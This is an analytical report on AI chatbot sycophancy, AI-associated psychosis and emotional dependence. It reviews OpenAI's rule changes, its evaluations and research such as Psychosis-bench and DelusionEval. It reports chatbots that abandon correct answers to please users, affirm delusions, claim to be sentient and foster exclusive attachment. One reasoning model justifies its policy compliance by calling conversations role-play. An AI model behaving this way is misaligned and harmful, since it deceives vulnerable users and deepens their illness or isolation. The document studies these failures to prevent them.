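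Sycophancy also affects questions with right answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical queries. In 14.7%, the model abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. In an experiment in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solving problems moved more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a highly sycophantic one.

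The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

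The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. It still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with no chatbot. It also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The extra-sycophantic version lost most of this benefit but did not push people further apart than the group without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would drive choices further apart.

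These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear to. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot did worse than a franker one, but they had no group without a chatbot, so they could not show whether it did worse than no advice. The tasks also differ, because a chatbot can give an investor useful information about risk while flattering them, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, and the user's pride is at stake. It would be a mistake to conclude from the investment tasks that sycophancy is harmless in personal conflicts, or from the quarrels that chatbots generally make people's decisions worse.

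The two teams also disagree about what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best. This might help explain why OpenAI's most vocal users hated an update that had done well in its A/B test. But the users in that test may also have been less critical or have seen less of the model.

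### OpenAI's promises and later measurements

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, test adherence to the Spec more thoroughly, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned earlier trials with volunteers for some releases. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had acknowledged that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

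At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The GPT-5 system card provided the first substantial evidence a week later. OpenAI had begun to score answers for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal in training, which directly addresses the imbalance of April. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

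This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy and that the training at least partly worked. The figures from real traffic are more persuasive than the test scores, because a model trained on a sycophancy score may learn the grader's habits as well as the intended behaviour. OpenAI did not explain how bad an answer with a given score would be, or what score would have stopped the release.

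It is less clear whether sycophancy can now block a launch. The Model Spec Evals of March 2026 partly fulfil the promise to test adherence to the Spec. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking ability and an earlier security incident. These evaluations show that the company now has a release gate for some kinds of misbehaviour, but they don't show that it would block a flattering chatbot.

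The commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and by the end of November OpenAI was letting them choose a friendlier personality. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* suggests that this can make answers worse. The study put the same questions to original and warmer versions of models, with and without a mistaken belief from the user, to separate errors caused by agreement from ordinary errors.

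Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the October 2026 Spec in which OpenAI wrote that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities.

OpenAI said in its post-mortem that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation containing personal details also raised it, even when the details were about someone else, while long neutral text slightly lowered it. A release test that uses anonymous questions would therefore underestimate how sycophantic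 the model is with the users it has the most information about.

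## Delusions: the 2025 reports of AI-associated psychosis and the rule that followed

During 2025, journalists and then doctors described people who had lost touch with reality while using chatbots intensely for weeks or months. The press called this "AI psychosis". Psychosis can include hallucinations and disordered thinking, but most of these people mainly had delusions, which are beliefs that a person firmly holds despite conflicting evidence. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots cause the condition. They find three major themes across the reported cases: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a chatbot that is conscious or godlike, and a chatbot that returns the user's romantic love.

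Most explanations center on sycophancy, which OpenAI's April 2025 update had made worse. But a delusion usually takes much longer to develop than the few seconds it takes to produce a flattering answer.

### How a conversation could strengthen a delusion

Suppose a woman who has been sleeping badly keeps noticing the number 417 on receipts and number plates. One night she asks a chatbot whether the number could mean something. A friend would probably shrug or ask how she has been lately. The chatbot lists meanings that people have attached to the number and adds that few people are so observant.

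She collects more sightings, and the chatbot connects them into a theory. A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so the theory soon becomes a premise. The next day she opens a new conversation, and the chatbot's memory feature supplies a note about her "417 research". She grows more certain because a knowledgeable source seems to have reached the same conclusion, though it was mostly building on her own words. A few weeks later she asks for help with a resignation letter so she can work on the theory full time.

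Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, call this kind of process an "amplification spiral". They think it may arise when a chatbot mirrors the user's language, personalises what it writes, and validates beliefs without testing them against reality. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add two more factors, the model's tendency to invent facts (hallucination) and the user's own vulnerabilities. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that because chatbots are available all night, people may lose sleep and contact with other people, and either loss can raise the risk of psychosis.

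Researchers have observed several of these steps separately, but the full sequence remains a hypothesis. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in chatbot conversations, offers some support for the feedback step. When the model's replies took account of a running score of such language in the user's messages, the amplification weakened substantially.

### Three patients

The clearest case from 2025 comes from Denmark. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement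 and that, by predicting the stock market, he could protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed that April. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them.

He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, though staff gave him sedatives against his will. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use. His mania and delusions faded after he left, and seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

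In other cases, the psychosis had a more obvious cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose mania they attribute to substance use. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it may have made him harder to treat even though it did not start the episode.

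*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose illness clearly began before his chatbot use. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication, but six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

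Doctors can examine a patient and look for other explanations, which a journalist usually cannot do. But doctors publish the cases they find striking, so case reports are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### Press reports, health records and chat logs

Press reports came first and have the weakest controls. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a review that first circulated in July 2025, found 17 possible cases in the media, none of them clinically validated.

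Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a Danish study that searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening their delusions. Other patients seemed to benefit, for example by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the search could find only cases that someone happened to record.

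Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients in behavioural health care, they found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

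Early psychosis may therefore be an especially vulnerable period, although doctors may also ask new patients more questions. Patients with a first episode were not necessarily healthy before it, since 24 of the 28 had already received outpatient psychiatric treatment.

Neither study examined what the chatbots had written. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the full logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the model was known, most were exchanged with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages using 28 codes. On a sample, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

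The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. They often rephrased what the user had written, extended it, and added that the idea was unique and had enormous implications. The woman with the number 417 would have received similar replies.

One of the 19 believed that the AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that its employees therefore had to die. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

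The logs show in detail how the chatbots took part in the delusions. But Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary heavy users. Chatbots may well flatter people who stay healthy just as much.

### Cause, aggravation or symptom

In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes three ways chatbot use could be related to psychosis. Heavy use may be a symptom, like the frequent showers one of Sarma's patients takes during manic episodes. Chatbot use may also worsen an episode that was coming anyway, or bring it on sooner. Finally, it may cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, though Sarma thinks this is unlikely without some underlying vulnerability.

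Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. This is a good reason not to count every delusion about AI as harm from AI, but a weaker argument that chatbots are harmless, because chatbots, unlike films, respond to the user. Au Yeung and colleagues stress that a chatbot can elaborate a delusion together with the user. Carlbring and Andersson also accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking.

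The Danish student's case is the best evidence for causation, since his doctors looked for the usual explanations and found none. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, and someone who is becoming manic may write to a chatbot at all hours, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the heavy use or the mania came first.

The Vanderbilt team sorted its 28 patients by the role the chatbot had played. It amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, became the object of the delusion in six, and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. These numbers are rough because the raters worked from clinical notes and used a scheme that nobody had clinically validated.

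Aggravation is the best supported of the three possibilities so far. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could at least establish the order of events.

A developer can write a rule before researchers know whether chatbots worsen delusions or heavy use is only a symptom. If chatbots worsen delusions, a model that stops endorsing them will prevent some harm. If heavy use is only a symptom, the same rule does little harm and may lead a few people to see a doctor sooner. The dispute matters more for predicting how much a better model would help, because changing a chatbot cannot prevent an illness that it had no part in causing.

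### From the flat Earth to a rule on delusions

OpenAI's May 2024 draft of the Model Spec included a default called "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which told the model to inform people without trying to influence them. In the example, a user writes that the Earth is flat, and the model explains the scientific consensus. When the user insists, the model answers that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade anyone. OpenAI classed continuing to argue as a violation.

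This is a sensible way to treat a flat-earther, who is unlikely to come to harm. But with someone who believes the neighbours are poisoning the water, the model would give up after one attempt. The default was therefore a conflicting rule, though a mild one, because it still required the model to present the facts and did not permit it to agree. In the 2025 cases, the chatbots did much more than decline to argue, so this default cannot be the main explanation.

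OpenAI had dropped the default by February 2025. The new edition told the model to point out when a conversation seemed to drift away from the user's long-term goals. In a factual disagreement, the model should lay out the evidence and accept that the user can believe what they like. In the revised flat-earth example, the model promises not to pressure the user but repeats that the evidence shows the Earth is a sphere. These instructions and the rule against sycophancy covered ordinary false beliefs quite well.

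The rule was still narrow with respect to delusions. The edition didn't mention delusions or mania, and its example was a short disagreement about a fact that anyone can look up, whereas a delusion is often a private theory that no encyclopaedia discusses. Users could also turn off the rule against sycophancy, and someone with a delusion has a strong motive to tell a chatbot to stop doubting them.

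On 27 October 2025, OpenAI extended its rule on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The rule is at root level, so users cannot switch it off. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the change means the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress, and should respond safely and empathetically to possible signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI described this as making longstanding goals more explicit.

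In the company's sample conversation, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do that. It then suggests ways to calm down, such as a breathing exercise, and people to contact. The example gives testers specific behavior to check for and, unlike the flat-earth example, places the problem late in a long conversation.

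The word "ungrounded" leaves room for judgement. A model that challenges every unusual belief would insult religious users and discourage amateur scientists, some of whom are right. Tying the rule to possible distress limits this problem. But the Danish student probably felt wonderful for much of his eight weeks, so the model also has to recognise mania in someone who seems to be thriving.

### The first test scores

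OpenAI published a test of this behaviour on the same day. It measures how often the model avoids answers that break company policy when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.273 and the October version scored 0.926. The test did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version. OpenAI promised to include such mental health emergencies in its standard safety testing for future releases.

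OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were failing, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. The two scores therefore don't mean that 73% and 7% of such conversations go wrong in ordinary use.

The share of bad answers fell by about 90% on the automated test, but other measurements showed smaller improvements. OpenAI estimated that bad answers in difficult mental health conversations fell by 65% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers.

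These figures have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. The clinicians' judgement is still a useful check because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to track its performance. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. This estimate does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, because some people in any population that large will be psychotic or manic in a given week. Finding an effect would require knowing how many of the 560,000 would have been ill without the chatbot.

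The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a sign. OpenAI explains that even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones when a condition is very rare. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, warn that published figures on mental health conversations may reflect different definitions of what to count. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's figures, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because they counted patients whose records described harm, while OpenAI counted users and messages with possible warning signs.

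### Why a small A/B test would miss the harm

OpenAI judged its April 2025 update partly by an A/B test. If such a test compared 10,000 people using the new version with 10,000 others, a rate of 0.07% would mean that about seven people in each group showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

Counts this small vary a lot by chance. A count that averages seven has a standard deviation of about 2.6 (the square root of seven), so one group could easily have four cases and the other ten when the underlying rates are the same. Even if the new version doubled the rate, from an expected seven cases to 14, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about two times in three.

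The number of users needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. With p₁ at 0.07%, this gives the following numbers.

| Increase in the rate | Expected cases per 10,000 users of the new version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 2.4 million |
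| 50% | 10.5 | 112,000 |
| 100% | 14 | 34,000 |

ChatGPT has enough users for tests of this size. One per cent of its 800 million weekly users is eight million people, of whom about 5,600 would show possible signs. But a larger test helps only if it measures the right thing, and the April test measured signs of approval. A man whose chatbot has just agreed that he can save Europe will probably click the thumbs-up and come back the next morning, and the April test would have counted both in favour of the update.

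Counting signs of illness instead would bring back the problem of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of healthy users would flag about 100 healthy people in a group of 10,000, along with the seven it is meant to find. A short trial could also end before delusions had time to develop. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusions over days or weeks, and the Danish student took eight weeks.

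A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the conversations. If every test conversation involves a delusion, a thousand are enough to reveal a large fault without anyone becoming ill.

### Scripted users and replayed conversations

Outside researchers had built such a test a month before OpenAI published its own. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues introduced Psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. The simulated user starts lonely or curious, develops a delusion, shuts out other people's views and finally asks for help to act on it. In half the scripts, the user states the delusion and the harmful intention openly, and in the rest the user hides them in plausible requests.

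Another model scored each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for endorsing or elaborating on it. The average over eight models was 0.91, with scores ranging from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o scored 1.08 and GPT-5 scored 0.42. The models did significantly worse when the script hid the delusion. In about 40% of the conversations, the model never suggested professional or social support.

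The scripts are short and continue regardless of how the model replies, so they can't test whether a good reply would have changed the user's mind. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sending the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models in November and December 2025. The simulated user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually moves from odd experiences into psychosis. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

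Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did so within six days and repeatedly advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Haiku 4.5 reacted on the third day, which the researchers considered premature. GPT-4o took until day 22. Four models never did so, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had the best results on Psychosis-bench.

The two tests measure somewhat different things, and each model went through the month-long script only once. But the contrast in results is a strong reason not to rely on a single format, because a model can resist a delusion that appears within a few turns and still go along with one that builds up slowly.

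The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem on days 7 and 14, but in 30 days neither advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. This fits OpenAI's sample conversation, in which the model recommends outside help but also writes, "Let's keep talking." One argument for that approach is that a frightened person with nobody else to talk to may not be safer alone. But it also keeps the user in a relationship that may be reinforcing the delusion. More testing alone won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the rule should require.

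For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had newer models answer the users' messages in place of the original chatbot. The excerpts averaged about 19 messages. One measure was how often a model's replies endorsed a delusion, claimed sentience or showed related behaviour. The rate was 50% for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Progress was uneven across companies, and the rate was still about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20, also from 2026.

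Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or otherwise affirmed a bond with the user in 27% of its replies, twice the rate of the smaller, older Haiku 4.5.

These percentages come from unusually difficult conversations, which the researchers selected because the original chatbot behaved badly in them. But the test is probably too easy in one respect, because it leaves out memory and most of the preceding conversation. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

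The study also found how a model can get around rules of this kind. One Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, it frequently justified its replies as compliant with safety policies on the grounds that the conversation was role-play, metaphor or creative writing. Such conversations often are, and a model that refused to write fiction would be much less useful. But one person in the earlier chat-log study began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

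## Emotional dependence: a studied risk that did not reach the release process

People can come to depend on a chatbot without believing anything false about it. Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot, or attachment to it, that harms the user's wellbeing or relationships. A widower who looks forward to telling a chatbot about his day every evening is attached to it, and it may be doing him good. A translator who works with the same chatbot for eight hours a day uses it more but isn't attached to it, since she would readily switch to a better tool. The widower's attachment becomes emotional reliance if he leaves his choir because the chatbot is easier company, or if he panics whenever the service goes down.

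OpenAI defines emotional dependence in much the same way. It trains and tests its models using guides for identifying signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because users may never mention those other parts of their lives.

### The warning of August 2024

OpenAI publicly described the risk of emotional dependence more than a year before it published a rule or a test for it. GPT-4o could converse aloud and reply about as quickly as a person. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reported that early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought that such bonds might reduce people's need for human contact, which could help lonely users but affect healthy relationships. It also warned that a model that remembers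 personal details could encourage dependence, and it promised further study.

The same document pairs six other risks with specific safeguards. For example, OpenAI blocked speech in unauthorised voices and measured how often the block worked. The document lists no such safeguard for emotional reliance, which was defensible at the time because dependence takes weeks to develop and the testers had seen only hints of it.

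On Reddit's ChatGPT forum, posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began to rise steadily almost as soon as GPT-4o launched in May 2024. An automated analysis of the posts could have detected the trend by that October.

### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI kept its promise to study the problem. On 21 March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab presented a randomised trial and an analysis of real conversations in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*.

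In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

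The table gives the main regression coefficients, adjusted for people's initial scores, age and gender. A positive number means a higher final score. The last column compares people who spent equal time with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Scale | More daily use | Engaging voice compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Contact with people | 0–5 | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
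| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and had less human contact at the end of the month. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is only a correlation, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with people, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could be due to the season.

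Participants were randomly assigned a type of chatbot, so the last column is better evidence of cause, although the differences are small. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, but they were less dependent on the engaging voice than text users with the same amount of use. The neutral voice also did better than text at average use, but among heavy users it was associated with less human contact and more problematic use, so a colder manner did not reliably protect people.

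Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence than freely chosen topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions more than for comfort. A rule that only forbids affectionate language would not help someone who can't choose a holiday without asking ChatGPT.

The trial probably included few people like the widower after he left the choir. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and after the first week their mean dependence score was 1.45 out of 5. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

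### Three million conversations

The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), covered people who used ChatGPT for their own reasons. The researchers built 25 classifiers, which are prompts that have a language model check a conversation for a particular sign, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They ran these on more than three million conversations without any person reading them. They compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen voice users, and received 4,076 survey replies from the two groups.

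Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users in the detailed analysis almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users showed no change or a decline, but a small group triggered classifiers more and more often, an increase that an average over all users would hide.

The study could not establish why these people's behaviour changed. Someone might have sought comfort from ChatGPT after a bereavement, or ChatGPT's replies might have encouraged the change. The classifiers covered only English and could make mistakes, and people chose whether to answer the survey.

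The two studies also disagree about voice. In ordinary use, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the chatbot showed more of these signs in text. The difference in ordinary use may therefore come largely from who chooses to talk aloud and what they talk about. Without the trial, OpenAI might have concluded that voice was the main danger.

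### Five weeks from the studies to the April update

In the same month as the studies, OpenAI's leaders received a burst of strange emails. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, delighted users wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI therefore had a published warning, two studies and these emails when it released the flattering GPT-4o update five weeks after the studies. On 2 May, the company admitted that its research on emotional reliance and related problems had not "yet become part of the deployment process".

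OpenAI could have used the existing classifiers as a rough release test. Six of the 25 already label the chatbot's own messages for features such as pet names, personal questions and mirroring the user, so OpenAI could have compared their results on the old and new versions of GPT-4o. A sharp rise would have supported the testers' doubts. A high score would not have justified stopping a launch automatically, because a pet name isn't a harm and the team had checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples.

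After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process but announced no equivalent for emotional reliance. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same week, still without a test for emotional reliance.

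The Model Spec also had no section on users' attachment to the model until October 2025. The February edition's general instruction about the user's long-term goals might have covered the widower if he had mentioned his choir. OpenAI therefore mostly lacked a rule as well as a test, even though it had spotted the hazard early. Its research was separate from its release process, and apparently nothing required a research finding to lead to a release check.

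### Why dependence looks like success

A count of daily users doesn't distinguish the widower from the translator, because both open ChatGPT every day. If the widower becomes more dependent, the count improves, because he now also uses ChatGPT on the evenings when he used to sing.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not measure success by time spent, and that less time often meant the product had worked. It did track whether people returned "daily, weekly, or monthly", which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It often is, but people may also return because they are dependent on the product. The company's argument that subscriptions align its interests with its users' has the same weakness, since a dependent user is unlikely to cancel.

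This ambiguity had already helped the flattering April update pass its A/B test. In the "Code Orange" announcement of October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to the newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Some of those users may have missed a warmth that did them no harm, but return visits cannot distinguish them from people who had been growing dependent.

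In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI cites a commitment not to optimise answers for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To enforce that, the company needs a way to tell which time is beneficial. It could, for example, give the trial's dependence questionnaire to a sample of users before and after an update and report the results for the heaviest tenth of users separately.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

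When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without much warning. Many users protested, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend or partner. Within days, the company restored access to GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, which set off more protests.

The reaction is good evidence that some people were attached to one particular model, since they did not want the more capable replacement they had. It also fits the earlier survey by Phang and colleagues from November 2024, in which both heavy and ordinary voice users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress.

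The protests are much weaker evidence of emotional reliance. Distress at separation is one part of the dependence questionnaire, but a person can grieve for something that was good for them. Some people who protested had lost a writing style they liked or a set of prompts that no longer worked. People who post about a product are also not a random sample of its users, so we can't tell from the protests how common the attachment was.

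Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself hurt people who have become dependent on it. The release checks that OpenAI had described in May concerned new models, and a company could pass all of them without considering the model it was withdrawing. Giving users advance notice and keeping both models available for a time would be a small burden compared with that harm.

### The rule and test of October 2025

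On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level rule called "Respect real-world ties". Under this rule, the model should "support the user's connection to the wider world", even if the user sees the model as a companion. It may not take part in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones.

In one example, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand them. A good answer accepts the frustration and suggests talking to a friend or someone else the user trusts. A bad one agrees that people let you down and invites the user to focus on "what you already have here with me". In another example, a user confesses romantic feelings for the model. The model can reply kindly that such feelings are fine if they don't cause the user to withdraw from real life, but it must not claim a unique connection.

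Because the rule is set at the root level, it also binds developers of companion apps built on OpenAI's models. But part of it may be narrow, since it bars the model from "proactively" escalating emotional closeness and leaves open how far the model can go when the user initiates each escalation. The broader ban on harmful relationships should cover that case if the model can tell that harm is occurring.

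OpenAI published a test for emotional reliance alongside the one for delusions and built both from cases that its models had handled badly. The August version of ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI tested retrospectively, passed 50.7% of the time, and the October version passed 97.6%.

Other measurements again showed smaller gains. OpenAI estimated that bad answers fell by about 80% in real traffic, and clinicians found 42% fewer from the new model than from GPT-4o. The company also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of potentially heightened attachment. Some of them may be like the widower when he still sang in his choir. OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

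The test scores the model's replies, so it cannot show whether users become less dependent. The trial by Fang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. The text version of GPT-4o reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages, more often than either voice version, yet text users ended up slightly more dependent than voice users at equal use. Text and voice differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that reminders fail, but a developer should not assume that they work.

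### Comfort without exclusivity

A rule that made chatbots cold would harm some users. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and one suggesting that it may help prevent suicide. In their own trial, people who were already quite dependent after the first week ended the month less dependent if they used the engaging voice than if they used text. Someone with nobody to talk to at night may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot.

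In the trial, people who felt that the chatbot recognised their distress and showed concern had slightly more contact with others at the end. Those who believed that it shared their emotions were more dependent, as were those who saw it as a friend. These correlations are exploratory, and dependence may have shaped people's beliefs as much as the other way round. But the results suggest that a model can respond to a user's feelings without claiming feelings of its own.

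OpenAI's rule makes nearly the same distinction. When a user writes that they feel a little lonely tonight, the model can express sympathy and offer to talk about it or something else, but it must not say that it wishes it could hold the user or that their conversations make it happy.

Fang and colleagues go further and propose a chatbot that becomes more distant as a person uses it more and encourages them to see other people. The encouragement seems reasonable, but the distance is riskier because the heaviest users may feel most rejected. Among heavy users in the same trial, those with the neutral voice had the worst outcomes.

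Anthropic's 2026 constitution relies more on judgement. Under it, Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that is against a person's real interests, but reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This standard correctly allows the translator's eight hours a day, which she would endorse, and it also covers people who depend on a chatbot for decisions. But a tester would find it harder to score than OpenAI's examples, because the tester can't look up what the widower would endorse on reflection.

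Nor does the text guarantee the behaviour, as Claude Opus 4.7's affectionate replies in DelusionEval showed.

Tests also need to penalize excessive caution. A model that answered every mention of loneliness with a helpline number could score perfectly on a test like OpenAI's, because it would produce no forbidden content. A fairer test would include the widower both before and after he leaves the choir, and would mark the model down if it lectured him before he left or encouraged him to stay at home afterwards.

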